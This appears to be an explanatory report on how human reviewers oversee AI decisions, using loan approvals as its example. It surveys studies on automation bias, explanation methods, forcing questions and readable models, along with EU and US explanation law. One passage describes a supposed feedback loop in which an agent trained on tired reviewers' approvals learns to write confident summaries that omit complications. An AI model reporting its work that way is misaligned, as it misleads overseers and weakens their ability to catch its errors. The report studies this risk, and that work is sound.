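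Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they deliberately adjusted their attention to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. But some had also stopped paying attention without noticing at the time, so asking reviewers whether they read the files carefully isn't enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted mistakes.

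Even with such tests, people may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over from it after a failure.

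They argue that reviewers can lose both attention and skill. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, and its plans, actions and reasoning arrive faster than she can review them. A loan officer who used to assess applications herself learned which figures look wrong together. If she only approves the model's assessments, she may lose that skill, and a colleague hired later may never acquire it.

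Declines in attention and skill need different evidence. Attention can fall within an hour and recover after a break, and Anthropic's experiment offers some support for that kind of decline. Skill would have to fall over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and include no experiment of their own. They cite research on other uses of automation and AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. That research does not directly measure whether experienced reviewers become worse at catching errors.

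Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on her approvals could teach an agent to write confident summaries that leave out complications. Such summaries would make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. Each step is plausible, and they cite research showing that users prefer models that agree with them, but they present the loop as a risk rather than a measured effect.

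They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorize as they happen. Anthropic's figures suggest another reply, that users are already adapting, but often by approving everything or turning off the questions.

Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records would solve only part of the problem, because a reviewer needs attention and judgment to use an explanation, and she may be losing both. They think employers also have to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. The bank would have to pay loan officers to assess some applications from scratch, even though the model could score them in a fraction of a second.

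## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

A rested reviewer with plenty of time could read every explanation and still miss the same mistakes they would have missed without them. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a series of cases with an AI's advice, show explanations to only some of the people, and compare everyone's final decisions with the correct ones.

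### Accuracy can hide mistakes

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two possible goals. Augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy, which other researchers call complementary performance, means that the two together do better than either would alone. Augmentation is easy if the AI is much more accurate than the person, because she only has to accept everything it recommends, but the bank could then get the same decisions without her.

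Overall accuracy can also stay the same while a reviewer misses more mistakes. Suppose an AI recommends approving or declining 100 loan applications and gets 80 right. A reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the correct decision, since there are only two options.

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
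| Sees no explanations | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Sees explanations | 75 | 15 | 80 |

In this example, the explanations make the reviewer accept five more right recommendations and five more wrong ones. Her accuracy stays at 80%, but she now misses 15 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 10. Her rate of accepting wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, rises from 50% to 75%. Her rate of rejecting right advice, called under-reliance, falls from 12.5% to about 6%.

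*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions of excessive reliance, which can lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. Under one definition, people rely on advice too much if they accept it more often than it is right. The reviewer with explanations does, because she accepts 90% of advice that is right 80% of the time. Under another, people rely on advice too much if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. She doesn't, because she accepts 75% of the wrong advice and 94% of the right.

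For a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes, the most useful measure seems to be the share of wrong advice she accepts. We also need the share of correct advice she rejects, because she could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

### More confidence without more accuracy

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, published an experiment that resembles the bank reviewer's work. Their 37 participants did 3,735 case reviews, with cases from five datasets on credit applications, home equity loans, personal incomes, maternal health and card payments.

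For each case, the screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest attributions, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the other inputs. They chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied whether a case came with an explanation and which of eight kinds of Shapley value the explanation used, which differ in what they substitute for absent inputs.

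The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation.

| Substitute for absent inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
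| Values from other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| The same, but drawn separately for each input | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight explanations reliably changed reviewers' accuracy, but several raised their confidence. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of reviews above a given confidence level from 50% without an explanation to 61% with one. Explanations didn't reliably save time either, and those that used zeros made a typical review about 16% slower.

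The accuracy figures are imprecise. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with the highest-ratio variant (1.19) would run from about 77% to 87%. The experiment therefore didn't find an improvement, but it couldn't rule out one large enough to matter to a bank.

Participants' confidence and accuracy also diverged when the model was wrong. As its score moved further from the truth, their odds of a correct decision fell to about a fifth of what they had been, while their odds of higher confidence fell only to four-fifths over the same increase in error. Cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people, but the participants had little sense of when the model was misleading them.

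Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their results are consistent with this bias but don't establish it, because they report overall accuracy, not how often people accepted wrong scores. People can also become more confident in decisions they would have made anyway. The researchers have released the reviews, with the model's predictions and the participants' decisions, so others could calculate over-reliance.

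In this study, more concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that people find an explanation easier to use when its attributions are concentrated on a few inputs. The chart always showed four inputs, so the finding concerns how evenly the model's score was divided among the inputs and isn't evidence that people want longer lists. Lower confidence also isn't a defect in an explanation if accuracy stays the same.

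A standard test of faithfulness was no better at predicting what people would find useful. It removes inputs in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The variant that used zeros did best on this test, but participants rated it the most confusing of the eight.

Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts. They spent about 12% less time on a typical case than the others but weren't detectably more accurate. Only one of the five datasets concerned fraud. All five were tables of risk data, so the results may not carry over to text or images. The experiment also couldn't show whether people learn to use explanations better over months of work.

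### Earlier experiments and pooled results

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow this AI would have improved their accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

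Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 users in which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The other tasks gave similar results. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

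This average hid the pattern shown in the example of 100 loans. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations helped people resist the AI's mistakes, possibly because most of those mistakes were obvious.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by also giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, and by using explanations written by a person. Neither change significantly improved accuracy. Participants had good reason to make an effort on the reviews, because they earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

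Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 on people working with AI. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). When the task was to choose among fixed options, as a loan reviewer does, the second figure was −0.27. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

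The result did depend on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from a single study in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

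Some experiments may have left people little room to do better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment on fake reviews and found that even an ideally rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from combining the AI's judgments with people's. In such a task, we learn little about the explanations when people and the AI together do no better than the better of the two alone.

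A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), more directly measures how much explanations improve performance beyond an AI's advice alone. It found a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own.

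In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful interpretation of Vaccaro and colleagues' results. They re-examined the 74 papers behind those results and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on their answers. Only ten papers gave such feedback.

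When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the interval around that estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable.

They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, since none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows how this correlation could mislead. Participants received feedback after every case, and those who also saw explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI, but those who saw no explanations did just as well.

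Feedback is also harder to give at a bank than in a laboratory. A loan may take years to go wrong, and if the bank declines an applicant, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

### Explanations that are quick to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence in favour of explanations. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, this path went through a wall.

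The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but didn't help, presumably because following them took about as much work as solving the maze.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between effort and reward. A person can solve the problem herself, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. She is more likely to check if checking takes much less effort than solving, and more likely to make the effort if a correct answer is worth more. Consistent with this, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

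In the most extreme version, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version. The colouring depended on software that could recognize the AI's mistake, and a bank with such software could correct the decision without needing a reviewer to find the error.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the maze results. In the study, 200 people tried to work out someone's profession from a short biography, with an AI's suggestion shown above the text. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI reduced over-reliance on it when the biographies were easy, but the benefit disappeared as they became harder. On the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers than people without them. The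 trend across all the biographies was statistically significant, but the differences within the easy, medium and hard groups weren't.

The results are compatible because "hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes patience, but its answer is certain, and a highlighted path saves most of the work. Zhang and colleagues counted a biography as hard if people without AI disagreed about it, as they might if it could describe either a physician or a professor. Neither more patience nor knowing which words the AI relied on would settle such a disagreement.

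Predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan is hard in the second sense. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) says the cost-benefit theory has limitations that prevent it from generalizing to explanations of AI advice. The theory may also predict a benefit from few explanations, because developers have few techniques whose output takes much less work to verify than doing the task, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*

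### Making reviewers think first

Designers can also make checking harder to skip by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people and requires them to think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

The computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested adding steps to AI-assisted decisions, such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted both wrong and right advice less often. They also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose its review software by asking loan officers which they preferred might therefore choose the wrong one.

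Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants decided whether its work was ready to use. Before reviewing the draft, one group identified assumptions behind the plan, and another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

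The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so their preferences again didn't match what worked best. Judging a draft is quite different from judging a loan, but the assumptions question is easy to adapt. A reviewer who had to name an assumption behind the refusal might write that the missed payment was the applicant's own, and then check whether it was.

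Holding back part of an explanation might also force people to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared full, partial and no explanations in two experiments, one of which had 210 people correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but full explanations reduced it more. Ordinary explanations worked here too, on a task where people can often check a correction against a rule they know.

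### The verifiability hypothesis

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. This rule fits many of these results. Bar charts and highlighted words usually show how the AI reached its answer rather than helping the person verify it.

They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each connection once. A highlighted path through a maze is similarly easy to check. If the path crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution.

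Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence also outperformed both. One of the 21 cases where they didn't concerned lending, with explanations that showed how important each input was.

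This clean division is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld made the classification themselves when they already knew the results. They also concede that their theory may appear self-evident. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how verifiable each explanation is before anyone runs the experiment. The maze studies come closest, because they varied the effort of checking and predicted what would happen.

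*Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that explanations can also help people decide which cases to hand over to an AI. In two experiments, experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any case to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally makes its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The experts couldn't use the explanation to verify any particular answer. This result doesn't refute Fok and Weld's theory, which covers only cases in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision.

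They also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves decisions. That is true for a maze, where a valid path proves the answer even if the AI found the exit some other way. But it is wrong for a reviewer looking for a bad input, because she needs an explanation that is easy to check and includes what the decision depended on. She could quickly verify an explanation that listed only the applicant's income and loan size, but it would leave out the missed payment.

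In most of these experiments, people tried to give a better answer than the AI from the same information. The bank's reviewer can't verify a prediction of default on the day she reads it, but she can verify many of the facts behind it. A bar showing that a missed payment added 20 points shows her where to look, but she still has to search the credit report for the account holder's details. If the software printed the date of birth and address on that account next to those on the application, she could see within seconds that the missed payment was someone else's.

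## What explanation and what review does the law require?

A bank can choose whether to show its reviewer such a comparison. But the law often requires it to explain a refusal to the applicant, and sometimes to have a person look at the case again. Legislators wrote these duties in general terms such as "meaningful information", so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a lender must disclose.

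### A refused phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

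The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told her too little. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert said she would need the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

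The CJEU didn't adopt this list, but held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The agency must explain even a complex system, because CK must be able to understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them.

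The judges suggested that an Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. They didn't say which changes the statement should cover. The bank in the loan example could therefore tell the applicant about her income and leave out the missed payment.

The applicant could also find the mistake through a separate part of the GDPR, which, according to the judgment, lets people see the data held about them and check that it is correct. If the bank listed its 301 entries at ten words each, she could read them in about 13 minutes. She would also notice the wrongly recorded missed payment more easily than the bank's reviewer, because she knows she didn't miss one. She couldn't tell from the data alone whether the mistake affected the decision, so she needs both the full list and the short explanation.

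The agency had argued that further details were trade secrets. The judgment requires a company that makes this argument to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

### Who has a right to an explanation

CK relied on rules for decisions "based solely on automated processing". A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign each refusal. The CJEU made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This test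 has no numerical threshold, but in the SCHUFA case a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The situation is less clear for a bank that uses its own model, since the same company calculates the score and makes the decision. If its reviewer really does decide, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply, so an applicant could have a weaker right to an explanation because the bank reviews its decisions properly. Two newer EU laws partly fill this gap:

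| EU law | When it applies | What the applicant can request |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The decision is solely automated, or a lender draws strongly on an agency's score | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Assessing a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, and a review by a person |
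| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and no other EU law gives the same right | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Member states had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the directive's threshold is much lower than the GDPR's because automated processing only has to be "involved". However, the directive leaves unclear what the "logic" of an assessment is, which could be anything from the fact that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas.

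The directive also requires that the information lenders use about a consumer's finances be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. A bank with 301 inputs would need to justify using them, and another customer's missed payment isn't accurate information about the applicant. Enforcing this rule could do more to make explanations readable than any new method of summarizing, because the bank doesn't need to explain inputs it never uses.

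Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring because the directive already provides a right to an explanation. That seems correct for loans the directive covers. But the directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, so Article 86 could still apply to those.

The date Article 86 takes effect is also uncertain. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including systems used in credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, obligations that the amendment doesn't specifically address keep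 their original dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date of August 2026 as unchanged.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems qualify are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that introduced its model in November 2027 and made no significant design changes could stay outside the Act for years.

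### Four reasons under US law

In the United States, lenders must explain a refusal of credit whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a declined applicant to the specific principal reasons. Telling her that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

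This works well for the declined application. Her score was 52 points above the typical score. The missed payment, her income and the size of the loan added 50 of those points, so three reasons cover 96% of the difference. The bank couldn't mention only her income, because the missed payment added the most points. If the missed-payment entry came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the bank to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. She would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

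Four reasons convey much less when many inputs matter. If the same 52 points came from 52 inputs that each added one point, four reasons would cover less than 8% of the difference. In the earlier example of a vote among 301 inputs, knowing four of the answers made the outcome only 59% certain.

A list of four inputs also can't contain much information, whatever the model. There are about 335 million ways to choose four inputs from 301, so naming four conveys at most 28 bits, compared with the 16,100 bits that fit on a page. An applicant can use the list to see where to look for a mistake, but she can't use it to reconstruct how the bank weighed her application.

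Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons. The commentary allows them to compare an applicant either with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants. As with the choice of baseline for Shapley values, the choice of comparison group can change which reasons she receives.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't pick the closest phrase from a standard checklist if it doesn't reflect the actual reason. Guidance like this can change with the regulator's leadership, but the Act itself requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complex models.

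### Actual reasons and good reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, doubt that common explanation methods can give actual reasons. They mainly criticize software that explains an unreadable model by building a readable imitation of it. Their example is an imaginary law school that selects students by their admission test scores and college grades. On invented data for 150 applicants, a simple weighted sum makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six.

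Suppose the school uses the network and explains it with a straight line that matches it well for average applicants. A rejected applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network would require about 3.4. The software could fit a separate line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen object that nobody would then learn the rule that applied to everyone. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and would prefer legislators to confront the choice between a readable model and a more accurate one. In their example, the readable model makes three more mistakes in 150 decisions.

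This objection to imitations is strong, and the CJEU's judgment makes it stronger, because a bank that describes how an imitation works hasn't described the procedure it "actually applied". The objection is weaker when the explanation comes from the model itself. If the bank removes the missed payment, reruns its own model and gets a score of 92, it has learned something true about the model. Explanations can also differ between applicants without being insincere. In the law school example, the grades an applicant needs depend on her test score.

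Górski thinks even an accurate technical explanation can fail to serve the law's purpose. In earlier research, lawyers who saw passages that software had marked as important weren't sure what to do with them. Górski says people need a justification instead, which would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and show how they lead to the refusal, without weights or formulas.

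Like Zerilli and colleagues, Górski argues from the example of judges, who only have to give reasons. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard. Berlin's data protection authority already requires a justification when a decision involves automated processing.

A justification could suit a reviewer with little time. It needs only enough reasons to support the decision, however many inputs the model has, and the reviewer can check the stated facts against the file. But a justification can be convincing without giving the real reason for the decision. Górski accepts that a judge's stated reasons may differ from what influenced the judge. An appeal court can still test those reasons against the law, but someone reviewing a loan decision usually can't, because the law rarely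 says what income is too low for a particular loan. A bank could therefore decline an applicant because of a missed payment and defend the refusal by citing the applicant's income.

Testing whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the refusal could prevent this. Suppose the bank justifies the refusal by the applicant's low income and large loan. If it keeps those two inputs and sets everything else to typical values, her score is 60 + 16 + 14 = 90, and the model approves her. So the bank would also have to mention the missed payment, which she could then dispute. This test needs technical analysis that Górski would keep out of the applicant's letter, so justification seems better as an addition to that analysis than as a replacement.

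Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit mistakes. The rules would matter because a language model can write a persuasive defence of a refusal without any information about what caused it.

The CJEU is more optimistic about the existing duty to explain. It expects companies to find simple ways to state the criteria they relied on, and leaves courts to decide whether each explanation is good enough. Companies can do this most easily with simple models, and research that Górski cites found that banks tend to prefer simpler models when they are accurate enough. The duty may therefore be workable for many lenders, even if Babic and Cohen are right about complex models.

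### When a review counts as meaningful

When the GDPR permits an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person affected has consented, that person can ask for human intervention. European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on this in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

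The UK has a similar test. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

If "all the relevant data" meant all 301 inputs, no reviewer with a normal workload could comply. Regulators would presumably accept less than a complete check, but the European guidelines don't explain how a reviewer should choose what to skip. They also don't set a minimum time, although the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim seems too short.

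Courts have started to examine what reviewers do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A bank in the same position would need evidence of its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge as well as their signatures.

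How often reviewers overrule the model is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully they review, because both careful and careless reviewers will seldom disagree with an accurate model. Records of what they checked would be better evidence.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable a reviewer to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and reject it when necessary. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For credit systems, both articles now apply from December 2027, with the same exemption for most older systems.

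These requirements cover much of what a good review needs, but neither article sets a minimum number of mistakes that reviewers must catch. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation. Most errors might get through even if the supplier provides clear instructions, a warning about over-reliance and a button to reject the output.

Some financial regulators doubt that approval by a person is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026) reported in May, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think it is more important to retain overall accountability for AI. This fits the evidence that people miss many errors when they approve one output after another. A bank that is accountable for the whole process has a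 reason to test its model, check its data sources and measure how often its reviewers make mistakes.

Even with overall accountability, people still need a way to correct individual decisions. A bank could have a very low error rate and still decline this applicant because another customer's missed payment was entered in her record. She would need someone with the authority to correct the record and run her application again.

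## What can reviewers do instead of reading a full account?

Even a reviewer with that authority can't spend five hours checking 301 entries for every application. Her bank can give her less to read, or find another way to learn that a decision was wrong.

### Using a model short enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organizations should build readable models for serious decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. She mainly criticizes explanations that imitate the original model. The organization could use a perfect imitation in place of the model, but if the imitation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

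Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When each input means something to people, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm made at most a 1% difference on a fixed dataset. Reading the model helped more, because it led the researchers to correct the data.

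Shorter forms also contain fewer mistakes. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error. If the errors are independent, at least one would appear in 73% of forms with 130 entries, 95% of forms with the bank's 301 entries, and 10% of forms with ten.

Newer tests mostly find that readable models are slightly less accurate. A common measure is AUC, which in lending is the probability that a model ranks a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who repays. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the unreadable model had an AUC of 0.917 and the readable one 0.900, which the paper describes as a real loss. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found practically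 no difference. Its readable model, which adds up points from a separate curve for each input, scored 0.843, and the best alternative scored 0.844.

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data and on how simple the model is. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using a different accuracy score, which also has a maximum of 1. The best readable model ranged from 0.001 better than the best unreadable one to 0.064 worse. But logistic regression, the weighted sum behind most credit scorecards, was more than 0.4 worse on three of the seven datasets. On six datasets, the best readable model was the paper's own neural network, which a loan officer might not consider readable.

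In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an unreadable model on data from the lender Lending Club, used Shapley values to find the ten most important inputs, and then trained readable models on only those. The readable models produced results comparable to the original's with 88.5% fewer inputs. The bank's reviewer could read about ten inputs in 50 seconds and check them in ten minutes.

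A bank can also keep a scorecard and use an unreadable model to correct its scores. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) tests this on Taiwanese credit data. The scorecard alone had an AUC of 0.719, and the combination reached 0.776, about the same as an unreadable model alone.

They then predicted who had a bank account in four East African countries and measured how often the correction made up more than 30% of a result. This was 18 percentage points more common for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more common for people with at most primary education than for those with more. Part of these gaps may come from the formula, which compares the correction with the scorecard's predicted probability and so tends to rate low predictions as less readable. Still, a bank that uses such a model should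 check whether its poorest applicants get the worst explanations.

A bank also cannot easily tell in advance which readable method will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as loan approval.

Some models called readable are also hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that some methods draw such irregular charts for pairs of inputs that practitioners can't compare them with their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative allows only simple shapes. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as models with one curve per input and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs. *No silver bullet* adds that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that even interpretable models need explaining. The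 majority vote among 301 inputs is an extreme example, because its rule fits in one sentence but an approval can depend on 151 answers.

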